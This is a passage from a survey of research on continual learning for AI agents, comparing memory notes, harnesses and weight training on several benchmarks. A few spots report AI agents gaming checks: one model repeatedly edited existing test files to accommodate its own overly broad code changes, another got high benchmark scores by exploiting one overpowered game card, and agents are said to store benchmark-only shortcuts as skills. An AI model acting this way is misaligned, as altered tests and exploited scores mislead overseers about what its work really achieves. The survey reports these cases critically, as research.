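The researchers compared three learning methods, all with Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank writes short lessons from past tasks and, in this test, retrieves only the lesson whose original task is most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrites a section of advice in the prompt, and the model reads that section on every task. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent edit the prompt, memory files and control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task.

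The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at the end of each stream, averaged over all task groups in that stream.

| Drift | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Compound | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Average | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.4 |

By the end of a stream the agent has practiced every group, so these numbers mostly measure recall, and they are still small. The lack of any benefit under topic drift looks surprising given the database gains in *Continual Learning Bench*. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues score only correct answers, and the agent can inspect the database again for each question. *Continual Learning Bench* deducts points for every query, so remembering the layout improves the score even if the agent could have found it again.

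The researchers also tested each group before the agent had practiced it, which measures transfer. They report only the losses, as interference, but readers can calculate the full change from their averages in seven of the eight cases. Across those seven, practice on other groups did not help on average. It changed accuracy by about −0.5 points with ReasoningBank, −2.2 with GEPA and +0.1 with Meta-Harness. Individual cases varied widely. After practice on science experiments and software tools, Meta-Harness did about 6 points better on database questions it had never practiced, while GEPA did about 6 points worse on the incomplete tool requests after practice on databases.

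GEPA's loss came from its prompt. After the two database blocks, the prompt included advice to explore and test things before answering. On the tool requests, this advice encouraged the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user for the missing detail.

ReasoningBank keeps its lessons out of the shared prompt, but it always retrieves something, so when a group is new, every retrieved lesson comes from a different group. Lessons from two other databases lowered accuracy on a third by 3.5 points, and database lessons lowered accuracy on the incomplete tool requests by up to 3.2 points. A minimum similarity for retrieval, like the threshold rule in the first section, would block some of these lessons. But the minimum would be hard to set, because a question about one database was barely more similar to questions about another database than to completely different kinds of task.

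A threshold can't help with what Chen and colleagues call retrieval collision. The two kinds of tool request, complete and incomplete, use the same tools and nearly the same wording, and their average similarity to each other (0.667) is as high as the similarity within each kind (0.664 and 0.666). After the agent had practiced both, it retrieved a lesson of the wrong kind for 52% of the incomplete requests and 46% of the complete ones. Its gain on the incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5 under workflow drift. The stored lessons were still correct for the tasks they came from, but similar wording isn't enough to determine which behavior a new request requires.

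Retrieval worked well when the kinds of task were very different. After the agent had practiced all three groups under domain drift, it never retrieved a lesson from the wrong group, and it forgot nothing. GEPA was less reliable, because new and old advice have to fit in one prompt. When the compound stream moved from databases to tools, GEPA compressed seven sections of database advice into one section less than a third as long, and the 4-point gain on the second database later disappeared. Mixing the four groups from the start didn't solve this. GEPA's final advantage on the compound stream was 0.9 points when the tasks were mixed and 5.8 when they came in blocks.

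### Research projects that share a method

An agent may gain more from earlier work if the tasks need a similar method, even if their data and answers differ. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with short machine-learning projects in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. In each, an agent has 30 minutes to build a predictive model or find a formula. It can submit any number of solutions, then chooses one to be scored on hidden data.

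The projects come in nine streams of three to five. In one stream, the agent forecasts traffic on four different road networks. In another, it looks for formulas that become simpler after a suitable change of variables. One of the five formulas breaks the pattern, to catch agents that apply it without checking. An old answer can't solve a new project, so most of the projects are new tasks from a known family. Except in the reset run, each agent keeps its session and files throughout a stream.

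The researchers measured the final score and search efficiency, which is the best score so far averaged over the 30 minutes. The best score counts as zero until the agent has a working solution, so a quick start raises the average. The table leaves out the first project in each stream and shows gains in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Minutes to first working solution, with memory | Minutes, reset run | Gain in search efficiency | Gain in final score |
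|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 | 18.7 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 16.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | 7.7 | 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 8.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents started faster with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. The agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way to the deadline, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Sonnet's gain comes mostly from two of the nine streams, the formulas (+41.2) and energy forecasting (+18.5), and averages about 1.2 points on the other seven. Apart from some repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, each comparison uses a single pair of runs, so one lucky or unlucky project can change an average a lot.

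A further experiment tested whether the content of the memory mattered. On the energy stream, agents started each project in a new session with their own notes from earlier projects in the stream, notes from unrelated streams, or no notes. Compared with no notes, relevant notes raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points, and unrelated notes raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. The two stronger models gained almost nothing from relevant notes.

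This control, which the Memento experiments in the previous section lacked, changes the interpretation of the results. If irrelevant notes help as much as relevant ones, the gain over the reset run doesn't show that the agent reused what it had learned about energy data. Some of the unrelated notes were about forecasting other things, such as currencies and health statistics, so general forecasting advice may have carried over. Reading any notes may also have made the agents work more carefully. The comparison covers only four projects, too few to decide between these explanations.

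Relevant notes helped in some individual runs. On a solar-power project, one agent got the idea of modeling a repeating daily pattern from its notes, then checked the new data and found that the pattern repeated every 288 measurements instead of the 96 it had seen before. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated notes, but by the end the errors were 0.41 and 0.48.

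In another run, closely matching notes led Sonnet to settle on the kind of model they recommended. It had a working solution after 9 minutes instead of 21, but its final error was 0.588, higher than the 0.543 with unrelated notes and 0.538 with no memory. After running out of time on one project, Opus 5 drew the sensible lesson that it should save a simple solution within the first few minutes. It then explored so little on the next project that it did worse than its reset run, though a busy computer may have contributed.

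### Ordinary tasks without a reset

The benchmarks so far use tasks chosen for their shared structure, which favors memory. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) runs existing tasks that were not designed for learning, one after another in a single session. One set, GAIA2, consists of requests to an assistant on a simulated phone, up to 20 per session. The other, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of software issues from 11 projects. Each session presents up to 40 issues from one project, in the order they arose. The conversation and the agent's files carry over from one task to the next.

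Experience did not raise the success rate. Averaged over three sets of tasks, the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of those in their reset runs, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by 5.9 points. Consistency fell even where the average barely changed. On the software issues, GPT-5.4's average changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

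Experience did reduce the work. The models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task, and on the software issues they inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files because they were already familiar with the project. This matches the results from the research projects, where memory mainly made agents faster. It also helps explain the positive results on software repairs in *Continual Learning Bench*, which rewards finishing in fewer steps, so an agent can score higher there without solving more issues.

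Agents that saved effort also checked less. On the simulated phone, one agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it on later tasks where that limit might be too low. Across 1,574 runs with similar scripts, the success rate was 77.2% when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7% when it checked that the list was complete. The tasks weren't matched, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. In the long software sessions, DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in separate sessions, often to accommodate its own overly broad changes.

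Keeping more of the history lowered scores. By default, the harness summarizes older material as the session approaches 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When the session had room for a million tokens, the three models scored 4.3 to 15.1 points lower on the software issues than in their reset runs.

Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on phone tasks inside long sessions. Before training, it scored 20.2 points lower on software issues in a long session than in separate ones. Training cut that gap to 6.0 points, although it included no software work. After training on the same phone tasks in isolation, the gap was 21.9 points. Skill in handling a long history seems to transfer to a new domain, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that models need practice using what they retrieve. But this skill is in the model's weights, and even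 the trained model did better on software issues without any history.

### Practicing one unfamiliar game

EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is a simpler test of whether an agent gets better at one task by repeating it. The agent repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about wilderness exploration. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably didn't memorize it in training. The agent has the rulebook and can keep notes. Each playthrough offers up to 21 objectives.

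Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported at launch in July 2026 that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes. The game's main hazard is fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few of the possible starting decks, though the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Giving them an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the only problem.

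That result no longer holds for newer models. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compares agents given ten playthroughs with agents given two. Both are scored on the better of their last two playthroughs, so the difference measures the value of eight more playthroughs of practice. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch attributes the change to better note-taking by more capable models.

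The test may still understate what agents can learn. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found in July that agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes, and it recommended forcing agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models do this on their own. Longer practice doesn't seem to help much, since runs of 18 playthroughs brought little further improvement.

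High scores on the game can also come from a single discovery. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in Epoch's study had used the same card. Epoch now bans it because it lets a player skip most of the tactics the benchmark is supposed to test.

The game was probably absent, or nearly absent, from the models' pretraining data, but after the first playthrough the agent has a record of it in memory. The recent gains show that notes can help an agent learn a task its training didn't cover, but not that the notes would help with a different game.

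### Which sequences contain new kinds of problem

Two other benchmarks control how later tasks relate to earlier ones. The first is AgentCL, which Yiheng Shu and colleagues introduced in 2026. According to Qin and colleagues, its task streams cover coding, research and reasoning, and test both memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned on separate tasks. In the second, *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent in a simulated home practices basic chores, such as putting a cup on the table. The benchmark then tests it on unseen chores that combine more actions, such as tidying a room by shelving a book, closing a cabinet and switching off a lamp. Success on these would show that the agent can recombine what it has practiced, though in the same kind of home and with familiar actions.

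| Benchmark | What changes between tasks | What a gain mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench* | The question, and sometimes the rules of the environment | Learning one environment |
| Chen and colleagues, final scores | The kind of task, every 50 tasks | Keeping what the agent learned on each kind |
| Chen and colleagues, groups not yet practiced | The kind of task | Solving new kinds of problem |
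| *Continual AutoResearch* | The data and the answer, while the type of project stays | Solving new tasks of a known family |
| *No Reset* | The request or issue, while the phone or software project stays | Working better in a known environment |
| EBR-bench | Only the player's choices and the cards drawn | Getting better at one task with practice |
| AgentCL | The relation between tasks, which the designers control | Reusing and combining earlier work |
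| *EmbodiedCLBench* | The combination of actions | Recombining practiced skills |

Chen and colleagues' tests on task groups not yet practiced are the only ones in this section that try memory on a clearly different kind of work, and they show no average benefit. These tests were a by-product of a study of forgetting that used one model and few groups. The main purpose of *Continual-ARC* is to compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

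## Familiar and unfamiliar tasks compared, and memory against weight updates

*Continual-ARC* lets an agent keep its experience in any form, so Lenton and colleagues could use the same familiar and unfamiliar puzzles and the same scores to compare storing notes with training the model's weights.

### The puzzles and the stream

In an ARC puzzle, a hidden rule turns one grid of colored cells into another. Under one rule, the output has a tile for each cell of the input, and the tile for each colored cell contains a copy of the whole input. Under another, the output just has one copy of the input for each colored cell. The same grid can be a valid input for both, so an agent can't work out the rule without demonstrations. The puzzles require basic ideas such as objects and counting, but no specialist knowledge.

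The agent sees each of the 25 puzzles in the stream eight times, for a total of 200 visits. About four puzzles are active at once. A puzzle typically comes up about three times before others replace it for a while. The median gap between visits to the same puzzle is 5 visits, and the longest is 141. Each visit starts a new conversation, so the agent has only what it or its harness saved. A label identifies the puzzle, which makes remembering easier than in most real work, where an agent has to recognize an old problem without one.

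After each answer, the agent learns only whether that answer was correct. Wrong answers and demonstrations count against the budget. After the final verdict, the agent gets one more turn to save what it learned.

### Seven ways to keep experience

Lenton and colleagues used two fairly small models for most runs, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, and added GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, for some. They compared seven kinds of learner:

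- A demonstration cache is the baseline described earlier, which replays demonstrations the model has already paid for. The model has no tools and no other memory.
- A program library also asks the model to write the rule as a Python program, and keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations. When the puzzle returns, the library runs the program first and asks for a repair only if the answer is wrong.
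- A harness as shipped lets the agent run code and save notes, files or skills as it sees fit.
- A harness told to save adds a message after every visit, asking the agent to save anything that could help with the puzzle later.
- A harness with expert guidance has the instructions mentioned earlier, to check, save and reuse one program per puzzle.
- With a teacher's notes, GLM plays the stream and writes the notes, and Qwen, the student, plays with those notes.
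- With trained weights, Qwen plays the stream while training updates its weights to imitate GLM.

Each cell in the table gives the share of the reset run's spending that the learner saved, first on the seen test and then on the held-out test. All the table's harness results come from one harness, prime-agent.

| Learner | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 / −0.01 | 0.44 / −0.02 | 0.51 / −0.01 |
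| Program library | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.05 | 0.73 / −0.02 |
| Harness as shipped | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.08 | −0.05 / 0.06 |
| Harness told to save | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.26 / −0.03 | 0.42 / 0.12 |
| Harness with expert guidance | 0.03 / −0.01 | 0.74 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.05 |
| Teacher's notes, with guidance for both models | 0.34 / −0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Trained weights | 0.57 / 0.29 | not tested | not tested |

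The 95% intervals are up to about ±0.25 for the seen-test figures and ±0.1 for the held-out ones.

### Stored demonstrations and programs

The demonstration cache sets a low bar, but it saved more on the seen test than prime-agent did as shipped, with all three models.

The program library did much better because a working program solves a new grid without any further reasoning. Even without memory, GLM's wrong answers on the seen test fell from 2.97 to 0.88 per puzzle when it could write programs and check each one against the demonstrations before submitting an answer. The library's reset run includes the same checks, so the library's reduction of 0.81 does not include this benefit.

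Neither method helped on the held-out test. A program for one puzzle doesn't solve another, and a new puzzle has no stored demonstrations to replay.

### Why the harnesses remembered so little

The opening instructions told every agent that puzzles return with new grids and that demonstrations use up budget. Lenton and colleagues read what each harness had stored and found a different fault in each case.

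With GLM, prime-agent's stored rules were useful, but most of the time the agent didn't see them. It saved a rule in words for all 25 puzzles, but at the start of a visit it displayed at most six of its 106 entries, and it chose them before the puzzle was known. The store already held an entry on the puzzle for 154 visits, but that entry appeared on only 40 of them. The agent used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 visits, 23.7% on the other 114, and 24.7% on returning puzzles when its memory was wiped.

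With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent carried nothing from one session to the next. The harness keeps an entry for later sessions only if the agent marks it as global, and the agent never did so in 600 sessions. This may be partly because the harness was designed for one long run, where there is less need to pass notes between sessions. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, one of prime-agent's developers, describes a related system that improves itself during games such as Pokémon Red without ever resetting.

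The second harness, hermes-agent, retrieved its memory reliably, loading its saved skills on at least 174 of 175 return visits at each of three levels of reasoning effort. However, the skills were mostly general advice about solving puzzles, and they did not reduce the share of its budget that the agent used. At low effort, some files concerned particular puzzles. On return visits to those puzzles, the agent solved the puzzle 52% of the time and used 72.7% of its budget, compared with 81% and 37.8% on other return visits, though the files may have covered harder puzzles. The agent also ran code much less often with its memory (2.7 times per visit) than without it (15.4 times), apparently because it read its saved skills instead of testing ideas.

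The third harness, openclaw, moves a note into permanent memory only after the agent's searches have found it several times. The agent rarely searched, so the harness never moved any notes. The agent returned 333 times to puzzles it had already solved and never retrieved its earlier correct answer.

Lenton and colleagues also kept one conversation open for the whole stream. The agents learned from the transcript but lost what they had learned whenever the harness summarized it. Two harnesses got worse as the transcript grew.

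### Telling the agent what to keep

Asking the agents to store more in memory helped in only some cases. With GPT-6 Luna at high effort, prime-agent's saving on the seen test rose to 0.42, while the savings of hermes-agent (0.18) and openclaw (0.07) were within the range of chance. When asked, openclaw wrote notes, many named after a puzzle, but it read a note named after the current puzzle on only 1 of the 329 return visits with surviving logs.

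Expert guidance worked much better because it specified what the agent should store and where to look for it. With GPT-6 Luna at high effort, the three harnesses saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on the seen test, and GLM saved 0.74. So the harnesses could store and reuse a method, but the agents mostly didn't do so on their own. The guidance didn't help Qwen, which often failed to write an action the harness could read.

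However, Lenton and colleagues conclude that no harness method improved measurably on the unfamiliar puzzles in the held-out test. Of the 30 held-out scores for GPT-6 Luna learners with some form of memory, none shows a gain beyond chance after correcting for the number of learners compared, and four show a loss.

The extra runs showed one small exception. GLM played the stream three times with prime-agent as shipped, and played the held-out test 33 times with its notes and 29 times without. The notes saved 0.08 of the budget that the reset run used (95% interval 0.03 to 0.12). The reset run used only about 23% of its budget, so the saving was about 2 percentage points, or roughly a third of one demonstration per puzzle. The notes contained rules for other puzzles, written in words, and nobody has established how they helped.

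The guided version of GLM, which saved programs instead, gained only 0.01 over three runs. The researchers compared each run with a reset run from the same week. Such small gains are sensitive to the choice of reset run. The company serving GLM changed its setup after the first run, and comparing all three runs with the reset run from before the change would have given a gain of 0.10.

### A teacher's notes

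A small model may write poor notes, so Lenton and colleagues also gave Qwen the notes of a stronger model, GLM. With expert guidance, GLM had solved 98% of the puzzles in the stream and saved a program for every puzzle.

This helped only when the student had the guidance too. In the last 50 visits of the stream, a student without the guidance opened the saved program for its puzzle 7 times, while a student with it did so 30 times. The program would have given the right grid in 27 of those 30 cases, but the student solved only 17 of them. On the seen test, the guided student saved 0.34.

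To rule out retrieval as the problem, the researchers put all 71 of the teacher's files in the student's prompt, about 89,000 tokens. The saving on the seen test rose to 0.64, about the same as from training the weights. On the held-out test it was 0.02, no different from zero. They also had the teacher write the student a letter containing whatever would help most with future puzzles, including new ones. With the letter in its prompt, the student saved 0.25 on the seen test, but on the held-out test it did slightly worse than its reset run.

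These are the clearest results on the limits of the notes. The student had all the notes in its context and could use them on familiar puzzles, but they didn't help it with unfamiliar ones.

### Training the weights

Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen's weights with a method called DAgger. The student, Qwen, plays a visit itself. At each point where the student acted, the teacher gives the reply it would have made, including its reasoning, and training adjusts the student's weights to make that reply more likely. The student therefore gets corrections for situations its own mistakes lead to, which it wouldn't get from copying the teacher's complete games. The teacher also reads a page of playing advice that the student never sees. Training starts after the first 24 visits and continues between later ones, using all the games so far.

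The trained student saved 0.57 on the seen test and 0.29 on the held-out test, the only large gain on unfamiliar puzzles in the study. The researchers had used 23 of the 100 held-out puzzles to choose the training settings, but the saving was still 0.27 without them.

They then let the system learn from several users at once, each with 25 different puzzles. With two users (50 puzzles), the held-out saving rose to 0.40. With four users it was 0.39, apparently because training stopped too early. When they retrained the model on all four users' data at once, the saving was 0.46. More users bring both more data and more variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The program library gained nothing on the held-out test with two or four users. The researchers didn't test harness notes with more than one user.

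Part of the gain comes from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen did worse in the harness than in a simple loop without tools. In the harness, it solved 13 to 26 of the held-out puzzles per test attempt before training and 47 to 52 after. Compared with the simple loop, which used about 74% of its budget, the trained student's saving would be about 0.18 instead of 0.29.

Another part comes from advice on how to play that would fit in a prompt. Untrained Qwen guessed before seeing any demonstration on 35% of held-out puzzles. With the teacher's page of advice in its prompt, it did so on 5%, solved 22 to 33 puzzles and saved 0.09. The trained student never guessed before seeing a demonstration, and it saved 0.19 more than the untrained student with the advice. Lenton and colleagues conclude that the trained student also learned something about solving ARC puzzles, which seems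 right given how far it exceeded both comparisons.

### What the comparison leaves open

One objection is that the weight updates used examples from a stronger teacher, while the harnesses as shipped drew only on the agent's own experience. The runs that gave the student notes from that same teacher partly address this. The student improved on unfamiliar puzzles only when it was trained on the teacher's examples.

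But training and the notes used very different amounts and kinds of information. Training used about 21,000 of the teacher's replies, including their reasoning. These came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what fits in the student's context. The notes came to 89,000 tokens, mostly finished programs and demonstrations. The replies show how to approach a puzzle whose rule is still unknown, while a finished program shows only the result. The difference on the held-out test may therefore depend partly on the information itself, and not only on whether it was stored in notes or in weights. No run gave the student a searchable store of the teacher's full reasoning, which would be a closer test of episodic memory.

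Weight training without a stronger model's guidance also has no reported success. Reinforcement learning from the student's own wins stalled after a few early successes. In another method, the student saw the teacher's move in its context and trained on its own response, but it played worse afterward. Training cost about $1,250 for one user, mostly for 263 hours of GPU time, while saving a note costs very little.

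Lenton and colleagues argue that some notes could have helped with these unfamiliar puzzles, because the puzzles share building blocks. The program that generates the stream's puzzles builds all 400 of its rules from 160 basic functions, such as moving an object or filling cells. An earlier system, CodeIt, combined functions from the same library to solve 59 of the 400 puzzles from which the held-out test comes.

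They tested this in two ways. First, they told GLM to store small, general functions and build each program from them. By the end it had stored 75 functions, but 21 of them were complete solutions to single puzzles, and only one function appeared in more than one program. GLM showed no savings on the held-out test (−0.04). Second, they gave GLM the 131 actual functions behind the stream's rules. GLM used them on fewer than a tenth of the test puzzles and again showed no savings (−0.06).

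These results limit how much a better-organized library could have helped GLM, but a model that used the functions more readily might do better. The possible improvement on new puzzles is also smaller than it appears from the scale. With guidance but no memory, GLM used 2.60 units per held-out puzzle, 1.86 of them on demonstrations. Every new puzzle requires at least one demonstration, so even an agent that needed only one and never gave a wrong answer would use only about 0.62 fewer units per puzzle.

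Setup problems in the harnesses may also have affected the results. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including the one for reviewing its own memory, failed to load. When the researchers repeated 200 visits with the skills installed, the change in budget use was within chance. openclaw's memory search wasn't fully set up in the runs as shipped, but a short repeat with the search working still produced no permanent memories.

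The three authors work for Unify, a company that builds agent systems, and the results are unfavorable to three harnesses made by others. They disclose this and have released their code and run records so the harnesses' developers can check how they ran each system. They also repeated the main GLM comparisons under twelve other settings, including different gaps between visits and different limits on feedback. The ranking on the seen test barely changed, and gains on the held-out test remained small and inconsistent.

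### Harder puzzles and games

The main results come from ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks, and mostly from small models. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness. They ran fewer learners on the other two tracks, using Kimi K3.1 Pro at what was effectively its lowest reasoning effort.

The pattern was the same on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder grid puzzles. The program library saved 0.92 on the seen test and the harness with expert guidance saved 0.66, but both savings were slightly below zero on the held-out test. The harness as shipped saved nothing measurable on either test.

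ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. This track has 15 games in the stream and 10 others in the held-out test. The harness solved 65.8% of the stream's levels whether or not its memory was wiped, while the model alone solved 25.8%, so the improvement came from the tools and prompts rather than the memory. The harness's notes seemed to save 0.10 on the held-out games, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of learners compared.

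Expert guidance adapted for games raised the success rate on the stream to 77.5%, but the improvement was just as large on first visits, so it probably came from the playing advice rather than accumulated notes. The researchers didn't do the reset run that would settle this. They also didn't train weights on either track, so the only evidence that training has an advantage over notes comes from ARC-AGI-1.

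*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also examines an agent with fixed weights that keeps its knowledge in notes and scripts. Outdated notes made the agent perform worse after the task changed, and the paper describes a repair. When a new task began, every model tested split its memory into separate parts instead of reconciling the old with the new, and the models differed only in how they divided it. GLM did something similar in *Continual-ARC* when it saved whole solutions despite being told to save shared parts. Whole solutions are easy to reuse when an old puzzle returns, but they don't isolate what several puzzles have in common.

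None of these experiments tested memory with the strongest current models. Lenton and colleagues used one of these models, Claude Opus 5.5, but only to check how hard their puzzles were. Without memory, it solved 98.5% of a sample of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 91% of a sample of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and all 100 of the ARC-AGI-3 levels it played. With memory, such a model could still save budget by asking for fewer demonstrations, but its success rate has little room to rise on any of the three tracks.

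### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares prompts with weight updates on more realistic material, using one small model, Qwen3-8B, for nearly all its tests. Two of its eight methods, GEPA and ACE, keep lessons in a prompt and don't change the weights. Four update the weights: ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, a variant called SDFT that also keeps the model close to its previous version, and two forms of reinforcement learning, GRPO and SDPO. The last two compress earlier material. Cartridges stores it in a small added component, and In-place TTT stores it in a temporary change to the weights.

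In the first test, the model learns three kinds of task in sequence, starting with using software tools, then answering questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA gained almost 40 percentage points on finance during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. GEPA's loss resembles the one described earlier, in which new advice replaced old advice in a shared prompt. A store of separate episodes wouldn't have to discard the finance records to make room for biology, so this result is better evidence about keeping everything in a single prompt than about memory outside the weights in general.

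The second test concerns facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of the supposed changes were only edits to formatting or wording, so the researchers filtered these out, and they also gave credit for partly correct answers. Most methods then did no better on changed facts than the untrained model. The two reinforcement learning methods reached about 0.22, compared with 0.17 without training, which is a small gain on 50 test questions. Before these corrections, several methods had seemed to learn new facts and lose old ones. GEPA had the best score on changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, a drop that disappeared after the corrections.

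In the third test, the model reads companies' annual reports and predicts whether each share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. It learns from one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, and the researchers test it on both past and future years. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring performance on unfamiliar tasks, because future reports come from market conditions the model hasn't yet seen. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years, while SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62%. However, each year has only 50 test reports, and only one future year remains after the model has trained on 2019. Random guessing on 50 reports would often score between 43% and 57%, and sometimes as high as 62%.

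The fourth test uses chains of web tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. With ACE's notes, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 40.0%. The two methods used different models and different sources of experience, so we can't tell from these gains whether notes or weight updates work better. ACE also learned from only 25 to 30 chains, with none held out for testing, so we don't know whether its notes would help with new chains.

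## Full episodes against distilled lessons

ACE, EMMA and ReasoningBank turn episodes into lessons before an agent uses them, and the verified programs in *Continual-ARC* are lessons written as code. Other systems store the episode itself. Researchers disagree about which form helps more with unfamiliar problems.

Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) argue for storing lessons in *ArcMemo*. Suppose one solved puzzle combines ideas A, B and C, another combines D and E, and a new puzzle needs B with E and D with C. An agent that stored the five ideas separately only has to find the right ones and combine them, while an agent that stored whole solutions first has to separate the ideas in them. Lessons also take up less space. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that the store in Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts action templates from successful attempts, grows with the variety of templates and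 not with the number of attempts.

There are two arguments for storing full episodes. The first, made by Lampinen and colleagues, is that a later task may need a detail that seemed irrelevant at first. The second is that an unedited record contains no summarization errors. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) accepts both arguments. It warns that an agent may succeed through a shortcut that works only on one benchmark, then store the shortcut as a general skill.

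### An invented lesson, rewritten three times

Suppose an agent prepares sales reports with a tool that exports at most 10,000 rows at a time. Someone asks for a list of March's orders. The agent requests the whole month and gets an error, because March has 14,200 orders. It then requests one week at a time, joins the files and delivers the correct list. The harness turns this episode into a lesson, then rewrites the lesson as later tasks come in.

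| Version | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Episode | The request, the error message stating the limit, the weekly requests and the joined list |
| First rewrite | If a list of orders exceeds the 10,000-row limit, request it week by week and join the files. |
| Second rewrite | For large exports, request the data week by week and combine the results. |
| Third rewrite | For monthly reports, request the data week by week and combine the results. |

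Later, someone asks how many different customers ordered in April. April has only 6,000 orders, so a single export would be enough. The agent follows the third version, so it counts the customers in each week and adds the counts. If 1,000 customers ordered in April and 300 of them ordered in two different weeks, it reports 1,300.

The first version would have prevented this mistake, because April is under the limit. The second dropped the limit and the fact that the task was to make a list, and the third dropped the word "large". Each is a plausible summary of the one before. If the harness deleted the episode after the first rewrite, the agent can't recover the missing condition. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this gradual departure from the truth "semantic drift" and attributes it mainly to repeated summarizing.

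Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found a similar loss in a real system. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times while showing it one puzzle, whose rule was to recolor the largest object. The first version still included "max size" as an example of what to measure. By the fiftieth, the instruction was to find the objects with the highest value of an unnamed attribute.

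### Lessons that help at first and then do harm

To trace such errors, Zhang and colleagues built a set of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI Stream. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as choosing those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recoloring or mirroring. The agent sees ten solved examples and writes a program that makes the same change. Software generates the puzzles, so the researchers have a correct solution to each one and know its type.

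In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles with correct solutions and updated its lessons after each one. The researchers tested it on 50 other puzzles of the same six types and averaged ten runs. Without memory, it solved 38.6%. With its lessons, it solved 51.8% after 100 updates, but only 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400. With the original solutions kept unchanged in its context, it solved 76.6%.

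Lessons also got worse on other benchmarks. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent using AWM succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples. With lessons from 128, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below the score without memory.

In the study's best-known result, GPT-5.4 received correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, and it updated its lessons after each solution. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved 18.

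The drop from 19 to 10 overstates the harm, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Over ten repeats, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written all at once and 55.8% with lessons updated one puzzle at a time. A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model had solved in at least half of its attempts without memory. Accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first pass to 38.5% after the tenth, when 13 of the puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

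The lessons could also mislead the agent on a different type of puzzle. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw 250 puzzles of all six types but ended up with only two lessons, both about keeping the objects with the most common shape. On a puzzle that required keeping the largest object, it got all 10 test grids right without memory but only 2 with it, because its program followed the lessons and selected objects by shape.

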